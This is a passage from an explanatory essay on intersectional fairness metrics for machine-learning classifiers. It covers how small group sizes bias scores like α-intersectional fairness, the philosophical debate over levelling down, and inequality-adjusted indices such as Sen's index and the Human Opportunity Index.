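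Chen and colleagues also applied the best existing method only to the unprivileged group's predictions. That group still gained, the privileged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was similar to applying the method to everyone. The overall selection rate rose by just 0.01 on average. An employer or lender could accept that increase if it had room for slightly more people, but not if the number of places were fixed.

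### Later work still reports mostly gaps

Papers on newer methods for intersectional groups don't necessarily report the worst-off group's performance. *APFEx* (2025) evaluates its models by overall accuracy and by the largest differences between groups in positive predictions and true positive rates. *MIFair* (2026) puts several definitions of fairness on one scale using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Its training method greatly reduced unfairness on that scale with a limited loss of accuracy, although improving one kind of fairness on census data made another worse. Neither set of measures can show whether a gap narrowed because the worst-off group did better or because the best-off group did worse.

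A deployed system has the same weakness. Meta's settlement over housing ads limits what the company calls variance. This measure compares each group's share of the people eligible to see an ad, weighted by how many ads they normally see, with the group's share of the times the ad was shown. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if men make up 50% of the weighted eligible audience but 40% of the actual audience, the variance is 10%. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of 10% or less.

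The formula uses only shares, so showing an ad half as often to every group leaves the variance unchanged. Showing it repeatedly to the same people can reduce the variance without reaching anyone new. The measure therefore didn't reflect the drop in reach that *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* found by running the same ads with and without Meta's adjustment.

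Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggest why a platform might level down. When competition from other advertisers strongly affects who sees an ad, the cheapest way to equalise exposure can be to show the ad less often to the better-off group. The Meta evaluation also found a practical alternative. Splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost advertisers less.

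## Can the score be trusted when groups are small?

When groups are small, α-intersectional fairness (IFα) can indicate serious unfairness where there is none. The score depends on the lowest and highest of many estimated rates, and chance pushes those two apart. Most remedies leave much of the error or give small groups less protection.

### Why the lowest and highest estimates mislead

Suppose a screening test finds 80% of ill people in each of 16 groups, and an auditor checks it on 50 ill people per group. The groups are equal, so the corrected gap term is 0, the level is 0.20 and IFα at α = 0.5 is 0.10. The auditor sees only the samples, though. The standard error of each group's rate, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

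√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.057

Any one group's estimate is right on average, but the lowest of 16 estimates is almost always too low and the highest almost always too high. If the errors are normally distributed, these two are on average 1.77 standard errors from the truth, or near 0.70 and 0.90. The formula then gives a level of 0.30, a gap term of 0.67 and a score of 0.48, nearly five times the true value.

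The gap term accounts for 0.33 of the excess and the level for only 0.05. The gap term is more sensitive because it is a ratio of the worst-off and best-off groups' errors, and chance raises the first and lowers the second.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers and sizes of groups, all with a true rate of 0.80. (The normal approximation slightly overstates the gap when there are only 50 cases per group.)

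| Groups | Cases per group | Expected w and b | Level | Gap term | IFα at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.77, 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.74, 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.66, 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 200 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 5,000 | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

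Even with 5,000 cases per group, the score is 50% higher than it should be. The error is largest when the groups actually perform alike. If one group performs far below the rest, it will have the lowest estimate in nearly every sample, and that estimate will be right on average.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They found the same bias in all six summary measures they tested, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. A model can therefore look more unfair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age groups. Two IFα scores are comparable only if they use the same groups and similar numbers of cases.

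The 2023 benchmark has this problem too. Maheshwari and colleagues kept about 1,700 of the 8,502 Numeracy answers for testing. Split evenly across 16 groups, that is about 106 answers per group. If half of those are positive, about 53 are left for measuring each group's true positive rate. If every group had a true error of 0.26, the lowest measured error would be about 0.15 and the highest about 0.37 by chance alone. The lowest and highest errors reported for the unconstrained model were 0.13 and 0.39. The groups may still differ, but those two numbers are weak evidence that they do.

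### The weight also changes the noise

The gap term is less reliable than the level, so the choice of α affects how far the score is from its true value. The expected scores for the 16 equal groups of 50 are as follows.

| Weight | True score | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

As the weight on the worst-off group's performance increases, the true score rises but the estimated score falls. The estimate also becomes steadier, because that group's measured performance typically varies by about 0.03 from one sample to the next, while the gap term varies by about 0.10.

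In very small samples, the gap term can reach its maximum of 1 just because one group happens to have no errors. With 10 cases per group, there is an 84% chance that this happens in at least one of the 16 groups. It is more likely with better models. At a true rate of 0.95, the chance is still 72% with 50 cases per group. Setting a minimum for the denominator helps only if the worst-off group's error is also below that minimum.

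### Resampling and smoothing

The bootstrap that Maheshwari and colleagues used doesn't remove the bias, and may add to it. They don't say whether they averaged each group's rate or the final score across the resamples. Averaging the rates gives nearly the original estimates, so the bias stays the same. Averaging the scores increases the bias, because resampling adds random variation to what was already in the data. In the 16-group example, the expected lowest rate would fall to about 0.66, the expected highest would rise to about 0.94, and the score would rise to about 0.58.

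Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases, all with a true rate of 0.80, and built 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. None of 1,000 intervals contained the true variance, which was zero. After they subtracted the variance that sampling and resampling add, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. This works because chance adds a known amount to the variance. IFα uses the lowest and highest rates, which have no equally simple correction, so the method can't fix it.

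Smoothing adds some invented cases to each group before calculating its rate. Foulds and colleagues use it for differential fairness, and Maheshwari and colleagues combine it with the bootstrap. Smoothing prevents any group from having a rate of exactly 0 or 1, but light smoothing has little other effect. Adding one success and one failure to each group lowers the example's score only from 0.48 to 0.47.

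Heavier smoothing towards the overall rate works better. Adding 50 invented cases at a rate of 0.80 to each group halves every deviation and lowers the score to 0.32. But it also halves real deviations, so a group with a true rate of 0.60 would appear at about 0.70. Gohar and Cheng (2023) add in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* that smoothed counts may miss high-risk groups that don't appear in the data.

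### Leaving out small groups, or counting them less

Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that IFα needs a minimum number of cases per group, but don't give one. The usual minimums of 30 or 50 cases are far too low. If 16 groups all have a true rate of 0.80, each needs about 4,500 cases to keep the expected gap term below 0.10.

Few intersectional groups are that large. In the census data that researchers often use to test fairness methods, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. Lum and colleagues object that excluding such groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. Excluding groups also gives the developer an easy way to improve the score, since removing a group can never lower w or raise b.

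Kearns and colleagues weight each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. This keeps every group in the measure and makes the measure easier to estimate, because the smallest groups, whose rates are the noisiest, have the least influence.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that weighting the distance by group size leaves small groups with little protection. If the limit on the weighted distance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. A group may also be small in the data only because little data was collected on it.

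### Testing for a gap instead of measuring it

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that better statistics can't fully solve the problem. When groups are equally common and cases are sampled at random, any reliable test for the largest distance between a group's rate and the average needs a number of cases that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. The same limit applies to the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, which is never smaller than that distance.

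They propose testing something easier, which is the average distance for the groups furthest from the overall rate, such as the furthest quarter. This is a conditional value-at-risk, a measure of how bad the worst cases are on average. (They call the cut-off α too, but it has nothing to do with the weight in IFα.)

The test can detect unequal treatment without a good estimate of each group's rate. For every group with at least two cases, it calculates how often a pair of cases both have the outcome of interest. This frequency estimates the square of the group's rate without the upward bias that comes from squaring a noisy estimate. The variance between groups is the average of these squares across groups minus the square of the overall rate, and the test detects unequal treatment when this variance is large enough.

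The number of cases needed then grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 groups, and the square root of 1,024 is 32. If the auditor can choose whom to sample, and no group has too much weight, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of groups.

However, the test can miss serious harm to one small group. If 99 of 100 equally weighted groups have the same rate and the other group's rate is 50 points lower, the average distance for the furthest quarter is only about 0.02. The test also gives only a yes or no answer about the gap, so it can't replace a score that includes the level.

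Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test each group separately. They compare the share of a group that gets a favourable prediction with the share among everyone else, and ask whether chance could explain the difference. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions both inside and outside the group, they use a standard large-sample test, which divides the difference by its standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test. It first treats all possible rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts and flags the group if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

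A group of two people in the census data shows why small groups need the second test. The large-sample formula and the bootstrap both gave an interval for the difference of −0.204 to −0.192, which is too narrow for only two people. The Bayesian interval was much wider, from −0.190 to 0.488.

The method also shows when a group is too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before the test can detect one. For smaller groups, a result of "no significant violation" means only that there is too little data.

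Testing many groups also creates false alarms. Even if every group is treated fairly, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of flagging at least one. A stricter level reduces this chance but makes real unfairness harder to detect. The large-sample test also doesn't extend to IFα when groups have equal rates. The test requires a measure that changes smoothly with the groups' rates, but IFα depends on the lowest and highest rates, which don't change smoothly at a tie.

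A simpler safeguard for IFα is to calculate the score that groups of these sizes would typically get if they all had the same true rate, and to report it next to the actual score. In the example, an auditor who knew that 16 groups of 50 with the same true rate typically score 0.48 wouldn't treat a score of 0.48 as evidence of a gap.

### What a metric owes to small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this isn't only a statistical problem, because some ways of coping with uncertainty are unfair in themselves. The number of groups can be very large. With a plausible set of European attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, they count 2,592. They set three requirements for a fairness metric:

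- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have faced discrimination. It doesn't have to be higher for them either.
- Consistent conceptualisation: the metric must apply the same idea of fairness throughout. A metric that demands equality but tolerates severe discrimination against a small enough share of people fails this.
- Incentive compatibility: the metric must not reward people for avoiding data collection or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

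Weighting the distance by group size fails the first requirement and probably the last. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted distance is 0.007. If collecting more data raises the group's share to 20%, the distance becomes 0.14, although the model is no worse.

IFα meets the first requirement, since group size doesn't appear in the formula. Its incentives are mixed. Collecting more data on the existing groups tends to lower the score by reducing noise, which is a good incentive, but merging or dropping groups also tends to lower it. At any weight below 1, deliberately making mistakes about the best-off group improves the score too.

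Himmelreich and colleagues propose two metrics of their own, both based on this range for each group's performance m, where n is the number of cases:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The "optimist's" metric is the lowest upper limit of any group, and the "pessimist's" is the lowest lower limit. If the lowest rate among the 16 groups is 0.70, the two metrics are about 0.81 and 0.59, and the true rate of 0.80 lies between them. Both measure whether every group is served well enough rather than equally, so they could replace the level in a blended score but not the gap.

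The optimist's metric can discourage data collection because more data can lower a group's upper limit even when its accuracy stays the same. The limit is 0.76 for a group with 2 correct predictions out of 5, but 0.44 for one with 200 out of 500. In experiments on benchmark datasets, the metric generally rose as the researchers used more data. But they also trained the models on that data, so the rise may just mean that the models improved.

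The pessimist's metric is safer, though its formula fails for tiny groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, the estimated standard error is zero, so the lower limit is 1.00. A Bayesian interval like the one Ferrara and colleagues use would avoid this problem.

### Additive and interaction effects

Even with large samples, an auditor couldn't tell what kind of disadvantage produced a gap. Legal scholars distinguish disadvantages that add up, such as one for being a woman and another for being Black, from those that arise only from the combination. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tests whether metrics detect the second kind. It covers differential fairness and several related measures, but not IFα.

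They generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions: one with no bias, one with bias by one attribute, one with two biases that add up, one with bias from the interaction alone, and one with both additive and interaction bias. The metrics gave higher values for additive bias than for interaction bias, and the highest values when both were present. The metrics also rose steadily as the interaction became stronger, but they can't separate it from other causes.

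The ranking of the two kinds of bias is less certain because it depends on how strong the researchers made each one. Their interaction dataset also doesn't quite fit their definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which requires no overall gap by gender or race. A penalty that applies only to Black women still lowers the average for women and for Black people.

Some metrics also showed disparities in a classifier's predictions when the data contained no bias. Chance may explain part of this. The test set had 2,500 cases in four groups, with roughly 300 unfavourable outcomes in each group. If the true false positive rate was 5% in every group, the highest estimate would typically be about 1.7 times the lowest.

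IFα can't separate additive from interaction effects, because it uses only the lowest and highest rates. The two models below have different patterns but the same score.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | IFα at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive effects | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Interaction only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

In the first model, being a woman and being Black each lower the rate by ten points. In the second, only Black women are worse off. An auditor needs all four rates to tell the two models apart, and enough cases in each group to estimate those rates.

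## What moral choice does the weight express?

When the weight α is 0, only equality between groups matters, which is strict egalitarianism. When α is 1, only the worst-off group matters, which is maximin. Every weight below 1 rewards levelling down, which means making better-off groups worse off without helping the worst-off group. Values between 0 and 1 therefore commit the user to more than many egalitarians accept.

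### Positions on the scale

Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, states the egalitarian view as the Principle of Equality: it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Someone who accepts only this principle is a pure, or strict, egalitarian, and considers everyone doing badly just as good as everyone doing well. Likewise, a score with α = 0 gives a perfect 0 whether both groups have a true positive rate of 0.95 or both have a rate of 0.10.

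Hardly anyone holds the pure view. Pluralist egalitarians want both more equality and a larger sum of benefits, so they have to weigh one against the other. Parfit asks them to compare an outcome where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and the other half are at some lower number, N. He asks how high N must be for the unequal outcome to be better. Parfit thinks pluralists have no principled way to answer and can only say what seems right to them.

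A blended score does rank the two outcomes. If the gap is measured as a difference, they tie when N = 200 − 50α, which is 175 at α = 0.5. But everyone is better off under the unequal outcome once N passes 150. At α = 0.5 and N = 170, the score therefore still ranks the equal outcome first, although it leaves everyone worse off.

Parfit calls people who accept such verdicts Strong Egalitarians. Moderates also think inequality is bad, but hold that it never makes an outcome worse overall unless the outcome is worse for somebody. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: everyone is at 100; half are at 100 and half at 200; or half are at 70 and half at 200. A Moderate ranks the second outcome above the first and can still rank the third below both. No value of α puts the second outcome above the first, because the worst-off are at 100 in each. A score can weigh equality against something else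 and still produce the Moderate's ranking. For example, giving a weight of 0.7 to the average and 0.3 to the difference yields 70, 75 and 55.5 points (higher is better here). Blended scores cannot produce this ranking because they weigh equality against the worst-off group's performance alone, so a gain for the best-off group can only count against a model.

The best-known defence of something like α = 1 is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society's inequalities should benefit its least advantaged members as much as possible. Parfit finds three incompatible answers in Rawls's text about a case in which one of two people could gain while the other stayed the same: that equality is better, that the outcomes are equally good, and that the unequal outcome is better. Any α below 1 favours equality, and α = 1 gives a tie. No α gives the third answer, which Parfit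 takes to be Rawls's real view. Rawls also meant the principle for the basic structure of society, alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity, so it is weak support for applying maximin to a single classifier.

### Priority and sufficiency

Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. It differs from a concern for equality, though the two sound alike, because a prioritarian cares about how badly off someone is, whether or not others are doing better. Parfit illustrates the difference with people high up a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

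One simple prioritarian formula adds up the square roots of the groups' performances, so a point gained at 0.50 counts for more than a point gained at 0.90. The table compares this formula with the weight, for groups of equal size. The last column shows a sufficientarian rule, under which it matters only whether everyone has enough, defined here as a true positive rate of 0.60.

| Choice of w and b | α = 0 | α between 0 and 1 | α = 1 | Square roots | At least 0.60 |
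|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.60) or (0.65, 0.95) | First | Depends on α | Second | Second | Second |
| (0.65, 0.75) or (0.65, 0.95) | First | First | Tie | Second | Both pass |
| (0.65, 0.70) or (0.64, 0.95) | First | First | First | Second | Both pass |

In the bottom row, under the square-root formula, a 25-point gain for the other group outweighs a one-point loss for the worst-off group. No weight allows that trade, because the first model has both the higher score for the worst-off group and the narrower gap. A prioritarian who gave far more priority to the worst-off could reject it too, and maximin is the extreme version of that view. Parfit finds maximin implausible for anyone who doesn't care about relative standing, because it lets the smallest benefit to the worst-off group outweigh any benefit, however large, to the rest.

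Sufficientarians disagree with the scale even more when there isn't enough for everyone. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with forty units between them. If each person gets four units, everyone dies, but unequal shares can keep eight people alive. Measured in units of food, equal shares have the higher minimum and the smaller gap, so the outcome in which all ten die scores best at every α from 0 to 1.

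### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's objection to egalitarianism concerns what the Principle of Equality implies. If inequality is bad, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better, however it comes about. An egalitarian would have to say this even of a natural disaster that stripped the better-off of everything extra they had and helped no one. Likewise, if it is bad that some people can see while others are blind, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even without giving their eyes to anyone. Many people find these conclusions absurd.

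The objection is that blinding people for the sake of equality would not be good in any way. Replying that nobody should do it doesn't answer this, because pluralists, who value more than equality, already agree that it would be wrong overall. Parfit (2012) returned to this point, arguing that a moral theory can fail by giving an implausible account of which facts make outcomes better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

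Blended scores are open to a cruder version of the objection, because levelling down improves the total score and not just one part of it. A defender could reply that the score measures only fairness, and that accuracy and other benefits are assessed separately. This pluralist position is coherent, but it fits poorly with α-intersectional fairness (IFα), which is itself meant to expose levelling down.

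Parfit thought the objection had great force but wasn't decisive. There are three main replies, and their strength depends on what the classifier is for.

### Equality as fairness between people

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are, because undeserved inequality is unfair and unfairness is bad. He still doesn't think anyone should be blinded, because equality is one ideal among several.

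According to Temkin, the levelling-down objection gets much of its force from a rarely stated assumption that nothing can be worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody. His main counterexample is a world in which the worst murderers live better lives than saints, which seems bad even if it is bad for none of them. Parfit worries that comparing murderers with saints comes too close to the question in dispute, so he drops the saints and asks whether it would have been better if Hitler, unknown to anyone, had suffered for what he did. People who say no need a better reason than that the suffering wouldn't have been good for Hitler. Parfit concludes that the assumption is less convincing than the objection it is supposed to support, which leaves the two sides with directly conflicting intuitions about levelling down.

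Temkin's reply is most plausible for classifiers that judge what people deserve. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a teacher who gives one group of students the B they have earned and gives equally good students in another group a C. If the teacher gave everyone a C, all the grades would be wrong, but one real unfairness would be gone. The reply is much less plausible for cancer screening, because a missed tumour is no less dangerous when the test misses as many in other groups. Even someone who sees a little value in that equality would be unlikely to accept an extra death to achieve it.

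### Competition for scarce places

Some goods are worth less to people when others have more of them. In *More on Positional Goods* (Crooked Timber, 2004), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods as those whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on where those people stand in the distribution. They argue that levelling down such a good can improve some people's absolute position. Education is the usual example. A bachelor's degree is more useful for getting a job when other applicants are less qualified (Cass, *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, 2023). Prioritarians and sufficientarians, who place no value on equality itself, may then favour equality as a way to help those with the least.

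Suppose an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, then fills 30 posts by lottery from those who pass. There are 100 applicants from each of two groups, and all of them are qualified.

| True positive rates (A, B) | People who pass | Jobs for A | Jobs for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60 | 150 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.90, 0.90 | 180 | 15 | 15 |

Lowering group A's rate to 0.60 is levelling down in terms of rates, but it transfers three jobs from group A to group B. Raising group B's rate to 0.90 has the same effect on who gets hired and gives the employer more qualified people to choose from. Competition is therefore a reason to care about the gap, but it is a reason to level down only if nobody can make the screen work better for group B.

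Critics doubt that the argument applies widely. Christopher Freiman, in *Priority and Position*, denies that positional goods give any robust reason to level down. Cass explains that letting some people have more education may create industries and jobs that also benefit the less educated. Cass adds that a government could instead weaken the link between relative education and employment, for example by making employers ignore qualifications the job doesn't need. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, returns to the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term, and defines these goods by their fixed or nearly fixed supply. For example, if three attractive jobs are open, the three highest-ranked applicants get them. Tyssedal thinks this definition makes it easy to see why Brighouse and Swift's claim about levelling down is false.

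Whether supply is fixed is a useful test of whether the argument from competition applies to a classifier. The argument is plausible for university admissions or hiring into a set number of posts. It is weaker for loans, since a bank can often lend to more people, and it does not apply to speech recognition, because one person's correct transcript takes nothing from anyone else. It normally does not apply to medical tests either, unless the clinic can follow up only a fixed number of patients.

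### Unequal treatment as a wrong

Some egalitarians object to how inequality comes about, not to inequality itself. Parfit calls this the deontic view. On this view, a disaster that ruins the better-off improves nothing, so the levelling-down objection does not apply. People who are worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, without any claim that the others be brought down.

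This is plausible for public bodies that owe everyone even-handed treatment, such as a police force whose face recognition software makes far more false matches for Black women than for Black men. But the view gives limited support to blended scores. If the wrong lies in treating one group badly, the remedy is to treat that group better, whereas a blended score also improves when the best-off group does worse. On purely comparative deontic views, though, treating everyone equally badly does remove the unfairness. Parfit also points out that if the only aim is to avoid favouritism, there is no reason to correct the result when an honest attempt at equal treatment fails. A gap that arises because one group's data is harder to collect might be such a case.

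O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, offers another option, which is that inequality is bad because of how it makes people live together. It marks some people as inferior, gives others power over them, and damages self-respect. On this view, levelling down can do some good. Cass quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's remark that avoiding stigma can be a reason to take advantages away from the better-off even when nobody else can have them.

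It can also make stigma worse, and Mittelstadt and colleagues give legal examples of both effects. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. White and Black residents could hardly have taken this as a sign of equal respect. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a lawsuit against same-sex marriage stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts ruled, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support. In each place, everyone lost the same benefit, so any score based on rates would treat the two cases alike.

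### Strict egalitarianism by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that most work on fair machine learning has adopted strict egalitarianism without anyone choosing it. Developers measure fairness as a gap because gaps are easy to calculate, and levelling down is often the simplest way to close one. The resulting systems behave as though only equality mattered, even if their developers don't believe that.

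They object that this harms people for no benefit wherever performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also argue that it shows a lack of equal concern, can add to stigma, and wastes a chance to deal with real disadvantage. Finally, they argue that it conflicts with most theories of justice, including pluralist, prioritarian and sufficientarian ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making a better-off group worse off is sometimes justified. A law might require strict equality, or others might be unable to compete until an entrenched advantage is removed. American colleges, for instance, often couldn't afford to fund every sports team as generously as the leading men's teams, so they would have to cut some of the men's funding. A developer might even lower accuracy for the largest group of customers on purpose, so that a company can't sell the product until it works for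 everyone. But Mittelstadt and colleagues think such reasons rarely apply in practice, because developers seldom say what they want equality to achieve.

A blended score partly answers this complaint, because the developer has to choose a number for how much equality matters, and other people can see and dispute that number. This is an advantage over a metric that measures only the gap, although a developer who picks a weight of 0.5 for convenience is still relying on a default.

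Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative. A regulator or developer decides how low a rate can be before it harms people, and requires every group to reach that level. They give each group its own decision threshold, try many combinations, and discard any classifier that is both less accurate and less fair than another. On American census data, demographic parity (equal rates of positive decisions) steadily lowered the rate for men. Raising the minimum rate instead increased the rate for women until it matched the men's, after which both rose together.

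A minimum allows levelling down but doesn't reward it, since lowering a group's rate never helps a model pass. With a minimum of 0.70, a model whose two groups' rates fall from 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.80 still passes. A minimum is also demanding when it is set as high as any available model can reach, because it then becomes maximin.

Levelling up typically gives lower accuracy than ordinary parity for the same degree of equality, because it makes more positive decisions, some of them wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and call for extra resources, such as more follow-up appointments, to handle the additional false positives. That isn't possible where the number of places is fixed. Their census curves come from the training data because they found the results on new data too noisy to show clearly, so the pattern may be less tidy in use.

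### Is group fairness egalitarian at all?

Hertweck and colleagues think this way of matching metrics to theories is confused, because theories of distributive justice are mostly about individuals, whereas fairness metrics compare groups. A bank that decides every loan by tossing a coin treats equally reliable individuals very differently. But it will approve men and women at about the same rate, so a group metric will show no unfairness.

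Hertweck and colleagues propose separating two questions. The first is how benefits should be shared among individuals. No real system achieves that ideal, so the second is whether the failures fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Group metrics answer only the second question, which they call a test for structural injustice. This test can check for equality between groups whichever theory is right about individuals. For example, a sufficientarian who wants every patient to get enough medicine can still check whether equal shares of men and women go without enough.

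On this reading, a gap is evidence of bias and not necessarily bad in itself. That seems the best defence of including the gap in a score, but it is also a reason not to reward every reduction in the gap. If a hospital's test misses more ill women than men because doctors recorded the women's symptoms badly, making it miss more ill men would close the gap without correcting the poor recording that caused it. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that demanding equality between groups still risks levelling down. They read the minimum rates of Mittelstadt and colleagues as an alternative test for structural injustice, based on whether any group suffers too much instead of whether all suffer equally. People can reasonably disagree about which test is right.

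Maximin is harder to apply to groups than to individuals. Hertweck and colleagues object that the group with the lowest average may not contain the people who are worst off. A few people in desperate circumstances can belong to a group that does well on average, and raising the lowest group's average would not help them. The researchers suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals, both overall and in each group.

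That suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as wages, but it doesn't work well when a test either finds an illness or misses it. The worst-off ill people are the ones the test misses. If one test misses 10% of ill people and another misses 40%, both miss all of the worst-off 5%, so maximin for individuals rates the tests equally. A group's true positive rate does reflect the difference, because it is an ill member's chance of being found. Rawls also applied the difference principle to a representative member of the worst-off group, as both Parfit and Hertweck and colleagues note. So maximin for groups makes sense as a rule about people's chances, and narrower intersectional groups make it harder for an average to hide those with the worst chances.

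For Rawls, however, the worst-off group is the one with the worst prospects in life, while a blended score uses whichever group has the lowest rate under the model. If a test works slightly less well for wealthy patients than for poor ones, setting α = 1 gives the wealthy absolute priority.

### A true positive rate is not welfare

All these theories are about how well people's lives go. Parfit explicitly assumes that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it, and blended scores need the same assumption. A rise in the true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.61 always means finding one more of every 100 ill people, but finding that person may matter far more in one group than in another.

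Suppose a test misses more ill people in group A, but a missed case does more harm in group B because people there have fewer other chances of a diagnosis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Missed, per 100 ill people | 30 | 20 |
| Healthy years lost per missed case | 1 | 3 |
| Healthy years lost per 100 ill people | 30 | 60 |

Group B suffers the most harm, but group A has the worst rate, so a developer who sets α = 1 to help the worst off would work on the wrong group. At lower weights, the score would also reward making the test miss more people in group B, where each miss does three times as much harm.

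The kind of error matters as well. A test can be equally accurate for two groups but wrongly clear ill people in one and wrongly diagnose healthy people in the other, so that one group gets too little treatment and the other too much. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the same error can be grave in one setting and mild in another. When police use face recognition to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government uses it to check that migrants are reporting as required, the danger is a missed match, which could lead to deportation. Doctors treat patients for rabies even after a negative result, so a false negative does much less harm than it would with cancer.

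Hertweck and colleagues compare groups by expected utility, the average benefit or harm that decisions bring to a group's members. A blended score could use expected utility, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, in place of a rate. Someone would then have to estimate how much each error harms each group, and the people affected may not agree on the answer. Plain rates don't avoid this problem, because using them means assuming that an error does the same harm in every group.

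## What other formulas combine level and equality?

Economists have long used formulas that favour equality but never reward levelling down, because the score rises whenever any group does better. Machine-learning formulas more often subtract the gap between groups from average performance or divide by that gap, and most of these can reward levelling down. Nearly all of them measure the level by average performance rather than by the worst-off group's performance.

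Model 1 has true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60 for the two groups, and model 2 has rates of 0.65 and 0.95. If the groups are the same size, the averages are 0.55 and 0.80. Both groups do better under model 2, so any formula that scores model 1 higher rewards levelling down. Some formulas pass this test but fail when the two models' rates are closer, so the comparison also needs a sixth model, with rates of 0.64 and 0.75. This model is also worse than model 2 for both groups, assuming the same group is worst-off under each.

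### Sen's index and the Human Opportunity Index

In 1976 Amartya Sen proposed adjusting a country's average income for inequality:

Sen's index = mean × (1 − Gini coefficient)

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two people drawn at random, divided by the mean. For two groups of equal size it is (b − w) / (4 × mean), which gives 0.045 for model 1 and 0.094 for model 2. Model 1 is therefore better on the Gini coefficient alone. On Sen's index, model 2 scores 0.725, model 6 scores 0.668 and model 1 scores 0.525.

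For two groups, the formula expands to 0.75w + 0.25b, where w is the worst-off group's performance and b is the best-off group's. Gains by either group raise the score, but a point gained by the worst-off group raises it three times as much. With four groups, the weights from worst-off to best-off are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

The World Bank's *Human Opportunity Index* uses the same structure to measure children's access to services such as schooling and clean water:

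HOI = C × (1 − D)

C is the share of children who have access. D, the dissimilarity index, is the share of available places that would have to move between groups to give every group equal access. Under model 2, a test given to 100 ill people in each group detects the illness in 65 people in one group and 95 in the other. Moving 15 of those 160 detections would give each group 80, so D is 15/160, or 0.094. With two groups, D always equals the Gini coefficient, so this index gives the same scores as Sen's.

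With more groups the two differ, because D only separates groups above the average from groups below it. If A is the share of the population in above-average groups, a gain for someone in a below-average group counts (1 + A)/A times as much as the same gain for someone in an above-average group. This ratio is 3 when A is 50% and about 2.1 when A is 90%. A disadvantaged minority therefore gets less priority than a disadvantaged majority, which is a drawback for intersectional groups.

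When one group has full access and another has none, D equals the excluded group's share of the population. With two groups of equal size, D is 0.5 and the index is 0.25. The World Bank's description of this extreme case, which puts D at 1 and the index at 0, isn't quite right.

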